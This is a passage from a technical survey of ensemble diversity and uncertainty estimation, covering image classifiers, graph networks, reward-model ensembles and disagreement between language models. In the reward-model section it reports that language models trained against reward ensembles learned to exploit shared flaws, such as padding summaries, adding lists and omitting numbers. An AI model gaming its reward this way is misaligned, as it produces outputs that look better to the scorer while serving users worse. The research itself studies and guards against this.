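$$\Omega=\frac{1}{KD}\left\|\frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z-\mathbf{1}\right\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squares of all entries. The penalty is zero when every number has a variance of 1 and no two numbers are correlated, whether they belong to the same head or to different ones. The heads must still classify the images correctly, so they have to do it using different signals.

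The table shows results for a small convolutional network trained on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Images from the other five classes and images of house numbers served as the unfamiliar inputs. The detection score is mutual information, except for the single network, where it is the highest predicted probability.

| Method | Prediction variance, familiar images | Calibration error | AUROC, other classes | AUROC, house numbers |
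|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 11.9% | 62.3% | 72.3% |
| Ten heads, weight penalty | 0.00005 | 13.5% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Ten heads, covariance penalty | 0.0093 | 9.0% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.0221 | 3.5% | 66.6% | 67.2% |

The covariance penalty increased the variance about 170-fold and improved calibration, but detection got worse. Gillis, Xu and colleagues measured this variance on familiar images, where members should mostly agree, so higher variance is not in itself an improvement.

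On stronger backbones, the covariance penalty did improve detection. With 32 heads on a ResNet-18 that was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10, replacing the weight penalty with the covariance penalty raised AUROC from 84.3% to 85.8% on images similar to the training data and from 89.2% to 91.2% on very different ones. Calibration error fell from 4.4% to 0.8%. But the plain heads had made detection worse than with a single network, and the covariance penalty only brought it back to about that level. Without an ensemble, the highest probability from the same network's original output layer gave AUROCs of 85.9% and 90.9%. A method that measures the distance to the nearest training images in the backbone's features did better still, at 88.7% and 93.4%.

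Gillis, Xu and colleagues conclude that whether restored diversity helps detection depends on the quality of the features. If the backbone gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, the heads disagree equally about both. Detection on the ResNet-18 was best at a moderate penalty. At eight times that strength, the heads differed more, but AUROC fell to 76.5% and 83.3%, and calibration error rose to as much as 20.6%.

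Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, instead asked for disagreement only on altered images. They worked with satellite photographs and with spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses and can run on low-power hardware. During training, they blurred each image with a probability of 30%. The loss rewards the heads for labelling the sharp images correctly and for having high mutual information on the blurred ones:

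$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average cross-entropy on sharp images}-0.3\times\text{mutual information on blurred images}$$

Blur was chosen because it made five separately trained networks disagree while preserving the broad layout of a scene. Mutual information in that ensemble was 0.02 on sharp images and 0.29 on strongly blurred ones.

The table shows how well mutual information detected aerial photographs from a different collection, UCM, with two types of backbone. The first two rows use three backbones with five heads each.

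| Ensemble | Transformer: AUROC | Transformer: FPR@95 | Convolutional: AUROC | Convolutional: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain heads | 93.3% | 33.8% | 91.3% | 35.7% |
| Heads trained to disagree on blur | 96.0% | 25.8% | 92.7% | 31.9% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 95.2% | 22.4% | 91.8% | 34.1% |

The new heads matched or beat the deep ensemble on AUROC with about 38% fewer weights, and accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. However, on land types that overlapped with the training classes, the convolutional version wrongly accepted 39.5% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 36.0% for plain heads and 31.2% for the deep ensemble.

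It is unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement itself, because heads that disagree on blurred images also give a less confident average prediction on those images. Anumasa and colleagues did not compare them with heads trained only to be uncertain on blurred images, which might detect unfamiliar photographs just as well using entropy.

### Graph networks

Networks trained separately can still collapse to nearly the same predictions. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as road junctions joined by roads or atoms joined by chemical bonds. In a message-passing network, each layer updates a node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy trained ordinary deep ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets, including citation networks, molecules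 and road traffic.

They measured the factor by which ensembling multiplies the typical probability of the correct answer. If a single network typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.50 and the ensemble gives it 0.60, the gain is 20%, roughly what earlier papers on image data had reported. On the main classification datasets for graphs, the gain was below 1%. In regression, it was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Ensembles of ten networks gave nearly the same results.

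The 20% figure is a rough standard. On MolHIV, a dataset of molecules, a single network's log loss was 0.115, so even perfect predictions would have raised the likelihood by only 12%. Gains also vary among image ensembles, and the log losses that Zamyatin and colleagues report for ordinary CIFAR-10 images imply a gain of 9%. Still, the gains in graph classification were well below even 9%, including on datasets that left plenty of room for improvement.

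The small gains came mostly from better point predictions. In regression, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean with the variance predicted by one random member, which discards all information about disagreement among members. On two of three datasets, this did almost as well as the full ensemble. In classification, the members gave nearly the same probability to the correct class. Separate training had still produced different weights, since a network with the members' averaged weights generally performed worse than a single member.

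### A road network where low spread did harm

The damage was clearest on PEMS, a road network where the task is to predict traffic speeds at places without measurements. The neural networks predicted a mean and a variance for each place. Vieira and colleagues compared them with a constant baseline that predicts the mean and variance of the training speeds at every place.

| Method | Log loss | Typical error in speed |
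|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess but had a much worse log loss, because its error bars were too narrow. Error bars of one fixed width, equal to the ensemble's typical error, would have given a log loss of about 1.2. The single network was already overconfident, so ensembling did not cause the problem. More disagreement could have widened the error bars, but the members agreed almost everywhere. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grew away from the measured places, while the ensemble's was low throughout and sometimes peaked at the measured places.

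Vieira and colleagues also tested two datasets under covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and testing. They trained on nodes whose neighbours are rarely connected to one another and tested on nodes whose neighbours are densely connected. On Artnetviews, the regression dataset, the share of variation the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%. The ensemble's gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on the classification dataset. The ensemble therefore gave little more warning than a single network when its errors grew. This test does not show whether each member's own predicted uncertainty rose.

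### Why neighbours limit disagreement

Vieira and colleagues attribute the collapse to smoothing. Message passing mixes information between neighbouring nodes, so it tends to give them similar predictions. All members also fit the labels at the training nodes. If their predictions coincide there and change only gradually from node to node, they cannot differ much at the nodes in between.

To make this exact, they define the energy of a set of predictions $z$ as the sum of squared differences across all edges:

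$$\mathcal{E}(z)=\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}(z_i-z_j)^2$$

Smooth predictions have low energy. Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the members' average energy, and let $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ be the lowest energy among predictions that fit the training labels. When every member fits the labels exactly, the bound follows in three steps.

1. The average energy of the members' deviations from their mean equals the members' average energy minus the energy of the mean.
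2. The mean also fits the labels, so its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$. The deviations therefore have an average energy of at most $\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}$.
3. The deviations are zero at the training nodes. For any such signal, the sum of squares over all nodes is at most its energy divided by a number $\lambda$, which depends on how well the graph connects the other nodes to the training nodes.

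The variance across members, summed over all nodes, thus satisfies

$$V_{\text{total}}\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

In a row of three nodes with training labels 0 and 2 at the ends, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 1, which has an energy of $1+1=2$, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the members' average energy is 2.5, their variance at the middle node can be at most 0.25. Two members that predict 0.5 and 1.5 reach this limit. The bound is looser when nodes are poorly connected. For a single unlabelled node attached to a training node, $\lambda$ is 1, but for a chain of ten unlabelled nodes attached at one end, it is 0.022, so the same spare energy allows about 45 times as much total variance.

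In an experiment on a row of 100 nodes, ensemble members that ignored the graph made very different predictions between the training nodes. The predictions of graph networks varied more smoothly along the row, and when the networks were deeper, the ensemble members barely disagreed.

The theorem limits how much disagreement is possible once the predictions are smooth, but it does not prove that training makes them smooth. Earlier theory shows that energy shrinks with depth when the weights are small enough, but whether they are depends on training. The largest gain from ensembling, about 14%, occurred on Chameleon, a graph where neighbours often have different labels. Fitting such labels requires rougher predictions, which may leave more room for disagreement. Vieira and colleagues present this as a plausible explanation, not a consequence of the theorem.

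Smoothness alone also doesn't make error bars narrow. The Gaussian process on the road network assumes smooth speeds but still became uncertain far from the measurements. The Bayesian graph network uses message passing, as the ensemble does, yet it beat the constant guess. Finally, the bound applies to predictions for individual nodes, so it does not explain why the ensembles gained so little on whole molecules.

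## Language models and reward models that share pretraining

In most of the ensembles described so far, researchers trained each network from scratch. Few can afford to do this with large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A developer pretrains such a model once on a huge amount of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. The members of an ensemble of fine-tuned models therefore usually start as copies of one pretrained model, and they may all be wrong on the same inputs.

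### Members that start from the same function

In the theory of very wide networks, ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs because each keeps part of the random function it started from. Copies of a pretrained model start from the same function. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, as that theory assumes, copies with the same starting weights and the same data would end up identical, even on inputs where the data don't determine the prediction. Any differences have to come from something that varies between copies during fine-tuning. Developers usually replace the pretrained model's output layer with a randomly initialized one, and they can also train each copy on a different random sample of the examples or show it the examples in a different order.

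Some of the agreement among models that share pretraining is justified, because the pretraining text is also evidence. Where that text is enough to determine what a sentence means, the models should agree. But comparing them cannot show how a different pretraining run would have changed their predictions.

Low-rank adapters let the members share even more. The developer freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and gives member $i$ two thin matrices, $B_i$ and $A_i$, whose product it adds to $W$:

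$$W_i=W+B_iA_i$$

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the two thin matrices of rank 8 contain 32,768 weights in total, while $W$ contains about 4.2 million. One of the two matrices normally starts at zero, so every member initially produces the same outputs as the pretrained model. Adapters can still change the features in every layer, so they restrict the members less than small heads on a frozen backbone do.

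### Reward models copied from one language model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between copies of the same pretrained model is useful. Each member of their ensembles was a copy of a small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with a new, randomly initialized output layer that scores text. They fine-tuned all of each copy's weights on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. To increase diversity, they left each comparison out of a member's data with 50% probability and counted it twice otherwise.

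They first tried active learning. Each method could select 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons to learn from, by repeatedly drawing 16 at random and keeping the one it rated most informative. Selecting the comparison on which the members disagreed most was not significantly better than selecting at random. Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that a similar method helped in about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks, but their reward models did not start from a shared pretrained network.

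Active learning can also fail because all the examples are about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on new labels sampled from these probabilities and measured the rank correlation between the variance across members and the ensemble's error on each comparison. The correlation was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, but the averaged predictions were well calibrated.

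A correlation of 0.36 is hard to judge on its own. Even ideal uncertainty estimates would have a correlation below 1, because an uncertain prediction can happen to be right, and their correlation would be zero if the true uncertainty were the same for every comparison. But together with the failure of active learning, the result suggests that the disagreement carried little information about where the ensemble was wrong.

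Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members lacked diversity because they all started from the same pretrained model. They conjectured that staying close to this model lets the members be fine-tuned with few labels but also limits their diversity. They did not test this by repeating the experiment with separately pretrained members.

### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the missing comparison between reward models that share pretraining and reward models that don't. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). The random seed determined the starting weights and which part of a common text collection the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25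 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data from the same source. The largest ones agreed with people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

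The reward models differed more when scoring new outputs. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, which favours responses that the reward model overrates. Given 64 summaries of a post, two of the largest reward models gave the highest reward to the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not.

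The largest reward models gave the summaries they had picked an average score of 2.88. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with a different seed scored those summaries 0.25 points lower, at 2.63, and ones with a different pretraining seed scored them 0.53 points lower, at 2.35. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed about half as much overrating as changing the pretraining seed. At the two smaller sizes, it revealed less than a third as much.

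Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used the average score to select a response from 64 summaries or 32 replies. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model.

| Task and reward model size | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
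| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining seeds gave the larger gain in every row, but most of that gain came from averaging the members' scores rather than from penalizing disagreement. Subtracting the standard deviation across members from the average score lowered the win rate of the largest summary ensemble from 90.0% to 89.5%, and using the lowest score lowered it to 88.3%. These cautious rules beat averaging mainly for the smallest summary models, and only by about a percentage point.

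Pretraining diversity mattered more under reinforcement learning, where the developer trains the language model itself to earn high rewards and penalizes it for moving away from its original behaviour. On the dialogue task, with the smallest reward models and a moderate penalty, the larger reward model gave replies an average score of 1.43 after training on a single reward model, 1.50 after training on an ensemble with five fine-tuning seeds and 1.51 after training on an ensemble with five pretraining seeds. With a quarter of that penalty, the scores were −0.35, 0.04 and 1.22. Even the ensemble with different pretraining seeds scored lower there than at an intermediate penalty, where it scored 1.75.

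### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the trained language models wrote. About half of the dialogue replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid contradicting the article. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds prevented none of this, because their members also gave such outputs high rewards.

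Disagreement among reward models about how much to reward a feature offers little protection if they all reward it. Suppose five reward models each add a different amount, between 0.5 and 1 point, whenever a summary doubles in length. Their disagreement grows as the summaries get longer, but even the lowest score keeps rising, so a language model trained to maximize the lowest score still learns to write longer summaries.

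The reward models had different pretraining seeds, but they all used the same architecture, pretraining text and human preference data. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so every member of the ensemble could learn to reward length, and the data did not show at what length this preference should stop. The preference data do not explain the lists in the same way, because lists were equally common in preferred and rejected replies.

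The larger reward model that scored the results was also trained on these human choices, so it may have missed errors it shared with the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, to compare responses, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse. Ensembles still did better than single reward models on this test.

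### Large differences from fine-tuning alone

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that fine-tuning seeds can produce considerable diversity, although the reward-model results might suggest otherwise. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had identical pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

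On ordinary test sentences, every copy was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains the same words as "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Since there were only two possible answers, the worst and best copies must have disagreed on 66% of the pairs.

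Shared pretraining evidently does not confine the copies to one solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' analysis of the same 100 copies, which found that those using sentence structure and those relying on shared words lay in separate low regions of the training loss. Fort and colleagues had already proposed such separate regions as the explanation for the diversity of image classifiers with different random starts.

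The variety was narrow, however. The copies behaved consistently on five of the six main categories in the shortcut test. In the sixth, which included the swapped sentences, even the best copy was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All 100 copies also got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples wrong, although some of these examples are arguably mislabeled. The range from 0% to 66% spans the lowest and highest scores among 100 copies, so an ensemble of five would usually vary less.

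The effect of the fine-tuning seed also depends on the pretrained model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate on test data was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Correcting for the limited size of the test set changed these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08, a tenfold difference.

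The findings on BERT and on reward models can both hold if fine-tuning mostly selects among features learned in pretraining. BERT's features could support both the word-overlap shortcut and a rule based on sentence structure. Either worked on most of the training examples, so small random differences could determine which one a copy relied on. In the summary task, the human choices favoured longer summaries, which pushed every member of the ensemble towards rewarding length. If the pretrained model lacks a feature, a few thousand fine-tuning examples are unlikely to create it in any copy.

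### Spread in scores and spread in preferences

The members of an ensemble can give widely different scores even if they share nearly all their weights. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained a reward model from Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. They froze everything below the output layer, added nine more output heads and trained the ten heads on about 50,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each head is a single linear layer with 2,048 weights, and the members differ only in these weights. On four sets of test prompts, the median variance of the ten scores for the preferred response was above 3.8. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the heads had learned meaningfully different preferences.

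Much of this spread has no effect on which response a head scores higher. A reward model is trained on the difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt, so adding three points to every score doesn't change the training loss. A later paper by the same researchers, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, therefore also reports the variance of the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

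| Prompts | Variance of the score, mean | Variance of the difference, mean | Variance of the difference, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the heads' scores for the two responses varied equally but independently, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a single score, or about 9.4 on the reasoning prompts. The measured variance was 0.09, so almost all of the spread on those prompts was an offset shared by both responses, which cancels when they are compared. On ordinary chat prompts, the heads still disagreed considerably about the difference between responses.

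Such offsets can arise when a feature is always the same for both responses to a prompt. A head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two responses have the features (10, 1) and (10, 0). A head with weights 0.2 and 1 scores them 3 and 2, and a head with weights −0.2 and 1 scores them −1 and −2. The heads' scores differ by four points on each response, but both heads score the first response one point higher. The shared feature cancels out of every difference between the two scores, so the training loss does not correct its weight, and each head keeps roughly the random value it started with.

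Training was also short. The heads received 2,060 updates at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and declined, so with the optimizer used, each weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. A common default draws the starting weights of such a layer at random from between −0.022 and 0.022. Some of the disagreement between heads may therefore come from their random starting weights rather than from what the preference data leave undetermined.

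Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that taking the lowest or median score in an ensemble makes no sense if each member has its own offset, because doing so partly selects the member with the lowest or middle offset. They added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The variance among heads that share one backbone can still be useful. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) trained the older language model GPT-2 80 times with a standard penalty for moving away from its original behaviour and 80 times with a penalty proportional to this variance. With the standard penalty, 29% of runs ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% with the variance penalty. But the variances averaged more than 4, so the second penalty was also much stronger overall, which alone would keep the model closer to its original behaviour.

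*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* compares methods under the same limits on how far training may move the model. Its method uses 20 heads on a fully fine-tuned backbone and divides each response's reward, measured relative to an average for its prompt, by the variance of the heads' scores for that response. With a language model of 7 billion weights, the trained model had a 5% to 7% probability of being worse than the original, compared with 28% to 64% when trained on the plain reward. With a smaller language model, the advantage was small under tight limits and larger under loose ones. The judge was again a reward model, this one trained on human preferences.

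The success of this method is consistent with the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found. If variance tends to be somewhat higher where the reward model is wrong, that may be enough to make training safer on average but not enough to identify individual mistakes. As with image classifiers whose heads share a backbone, the reward heads cannot distinguish a bad response from a good one if the backbone gives both the same features.

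### Language models from different developers

Separately built language models tend to make the same errors more often than chance would predict, even though they differ in their pretraining runs and often in architecture and fine-tuning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each picked a wrong option at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

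Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they controlled for shared developers. On the first leaderboard, their statistical model predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different developers. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Having the same developer adds only about two percentage points.

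*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of agreement between models. It corrects for accuracy, like the error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues used, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

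Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that err choose them with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. Two models that both err, choosing independently, then agree 53.5% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. Across those questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread about evenly from 23%, roughly what random choice would give, to 100%.

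Mistakes in the answer key can also make good models look alike. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions and two strong models answer all of these correctly, both are marked wrong for giving the same answers. If both are really wrong on another 3% and agree on a third of those, they appear to agree on 67% of their shared errors. The effect is larger for more accurate models because they make fewer real errors, so it could explain part of the trend Kim and colleagues found.

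High overlap between models' errors remains common in 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a benchmark, reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each 80% accurate and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

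According to the benchmark, consensus does not make answers more reliable. But disagreement could still have served as a warning. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was wrong on 15.7%, so on about nine tenths of its errors, at least one model disagreed and had the right answer. Whether this warning is useful depends on how often the models also disagreed on questions that the vote got right.

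### Different wording and different answers

Disagreement is easy to count when models choose from a list of options. In free text, a measure that compares words would find more disagreement between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" than between "It opened in 1912" and "It opened in 1921", even though only the second pair differs in meaning.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare meanings. They use a score $s$ for how similar two responses are in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings. To estimate how far to trust one model's answer, they sample several responses from it and from other models, and compute

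$$A=1-\overline{s}(\text{own},\text{own}),\qquad T=1-\overline{s}(\text{own},\text{others}),\qquad E=T-A$$

where $\overline{s}$ is the average similarity over pairs of responses. $A$ measures how much the model's own responses vary, and Hamidieh and colleagues treat it as aleatoric uncertainty. $T$, the total, measures how much they differ from the other models' responses. The difference $E$ is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

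Suppose different answers have a similarity of 0. If a model always answers 1912 and the others always answer 1921, $A$ is 0 and both $T$ and $E$ are 1. If every model gives each answer half the time, $A$ and $T$ are both 0.5 and $E$ is 0. The subtraction also removes differences in wording, but only if wording varies as much within each model as between models. If each model always uses its own phrasing, and two phrasings of the same answer have a similarity of 0.9, $E$ is 0.1 even though the models give the same answer.

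Hamidieh and colleagues tested five language models from different developers, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on ten tasks that included factual questions, translation, mathematics and summarization. They compared two responses from each of the five models with ten responses from one model. AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a right one. On average, $T$ had a higher AUROC than $A$ on every task, with gains of 15 percentage points on questions that combine several documents and 13 on translation from German. On short factual questions, AUROC also rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two larger models that were current in early 2025.

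Disagreement between models helped most where a model kept repeating the same answer. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest $A$, wrong answers had a clearly higher $E$ than right ones. Sampling a model again won't reveal an error that it confidently repeats, but another model may answer differently. Disagreement was also most useful on ImageNet-O, where individual image classifiers are confidently wrong.

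$E$ alone was often a worse score than $A$. The table shows the error rate when a system answers only the questions it is most certain about, averaged over different cut-offs. Lower values are better.

| Task | Own variation, $A$ | Disagreement, $E$ | Total, $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions combining several documents (HotpotQA) | 30.4% | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 25.4% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
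| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 32.5% | 45.6% | 27.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.1% | 44.1% | 33.5% |
| Translation from German | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

$T$, which is how much a model's answers differ from those of other models, was best on all ten tasks, while $E$ did worse than $A$ on seven of them. Subtracting the model's own variation from $T$ to isolate epistemic uncertainty therefore discards information that helps predict errors.

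Across tasks, $E$ predicted errors better when the models tended to get the same questions right, not when they disagreed more. If only one model answers a question correctly, the other models' answers differ from it, and the correct answer looks uncertain. Summarization causes a similar problem, because two good summaries can emphasize different facts and differ in meaning without either being wrong.

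The method also fails if all the models give the same wrong answer, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest is common. The evaluation may also be unreliable, because Hamidieh and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, to decide which answers were correct. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a grader tends to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when they match its own.

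Ensembles of adapters would not require several separately built models. Hamidieh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which ensembles of low-rank adapters improved calibration, but they consider the amount of computation significant. They preferred models from different developers because near-copies of one model would give nearly the same answers, making $E$ small even if the model is wrong. Zhai and colleagues used adapters for ensembles of reward models in 2023, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that this line of work varies only the fine-tuning. But copies of one model probably phrase their answers more alike than models from different developers do, so their disagreements are less likely to be differences in wording.

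## Experiments that train ensemble members to disagree

In most of the ensembles described so far, the members differ because of random seeds, data or pretraining. Researchers can also change the training objective to reward disagreement and check whether the uncertainty estimates improve. This tests diversity as a goal more directly than comparing ensembles that happen to differ in diversity.

Most of these objectives have two parts:

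$$\text{average loss of the members on labelled data}\;+\;\lambda\times\text{agreement between the members on inputs from }Q$$

The developer has to choose the constant $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the second part. The methods differ mainly in $Q$, the inputs on which the members should disagree. These can be points from the whole input space, unlabelled examples from another source, hard training examples, or all the training examples. Repulsive ensembles also push members apart, but the posterior they are meant to match determines how strong the push should be.

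### Rewarding spread over the whole input space

A small ensemble can agree far from its training data just by chance. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, call this uncertainty collapse. Their method, Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), is for regression. Each network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance, and training repeats four steps:

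1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and compute each network's log loss on it.
2. Draw the same number of unlabelled inputs uniformly at random from the whole input space.
3. Compute the variance of the networks' predicted means at these random inputs, multiply it by a constant $\gamma$, and subtract the result from the loss.
4. Update the weights of every network.

Jain and colleagues sample inputs uniformly because nobody knows which unfamiliar ones will arrive. If there are $N$ possible inputs, the KL divergence of any test distribution from the uniform one is at most $\ln N$. Any other choice gives some input a probability below $1/N$, and a test distribution concentrated on that input has a divergence above $\ln N$. But the argument treats all inputs as equally plausible. An image with uniformly random pixels looks like static, so for photographs the method mostly rewards spread in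 predictions on inputs nobody will submit.

Far from the data, the labelled examples barely constrain the predictions, so the reward pushes the networks' predictions as far apart as possible. If predictions must lie between 0 and 1, the variance is largest when half the networks predict 0 and half predict 1. The width of the error bars far from the data depends heavily on $\gamma$. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest value that does not worsen predictions on held-out familiar data.

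The first test of MOD was to fit a curve to two clusters of points. An ensemble of four networks trained with MOD had wide error bars where data were missing. The error bars of ordinary ensembles were narrow in one such region, even with 120 networks, so chance agreement in a small ensemble cannot be the whole explanation. MOD's error bars stayed narrow near the data with $\gamma=3$ but were too wide everywhere with $\gamma=10$.

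The table shows the log loss of four-network ensembles on unfamiliar examples in larger tasks. Lower is better. The protein results are averages over 38 proteins, with 300 training examples each, and the age results come from networks trained on 2,000 photographs of men.

| Task and unfamiliar examples | Deep ensemble | Spread rewarded on training inputs | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein–DNA binding, strongest 10% | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.715 |
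| Protein–DNA binding, sequences mostly of G and C | −0.694 | −0.695 | −0.701 |
| Age from a photograph, oldest 10% | 1.310 | 1.263 | 1.129 |

Log loss on familiar examples also improved slightly in all three cases. On unfamiliar examples, MOD beat the plain ensemble in six of nine standard regression datasets and did worse in the other three.

Part of the gain came from better predictions, because the error of the predicted means on unfamiliar examples also fell. Calibration improved on the four datasets for which Jain and colleagues plotted it, where plain ensembles had been overconfident. In two rows of the table, though, the unfamiliar examples are those with the highest true values, which lie outside the range of the training labels. Almost any widening of the error bars would help there, but no baseline simply widened a plain ensemble's error bars by a constant factor.

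A search for DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein gives better evidence that the spread grew where it was useful. In each of 30 rounds, the search tried the ten sequences with the highest sum of predicted binding and ensemble spread. For 26 of the 38 proteins, the search found a better sequence with MOD than with the plain ensemble.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled examples

A developer who has unlabelled examples from another source can ask for disagreement on those instead. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT, for "diversity-by-disagreement training". They found it unstable to train all the networks at once, so D-BAT trains them in turn:

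1. Train the first network on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second network on the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled examples.
3. Give each further network a penalty for agreeing with any of the earlier ones.

With two classes, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that two networks give to the first class. The penalty on an unlabelled example is

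$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

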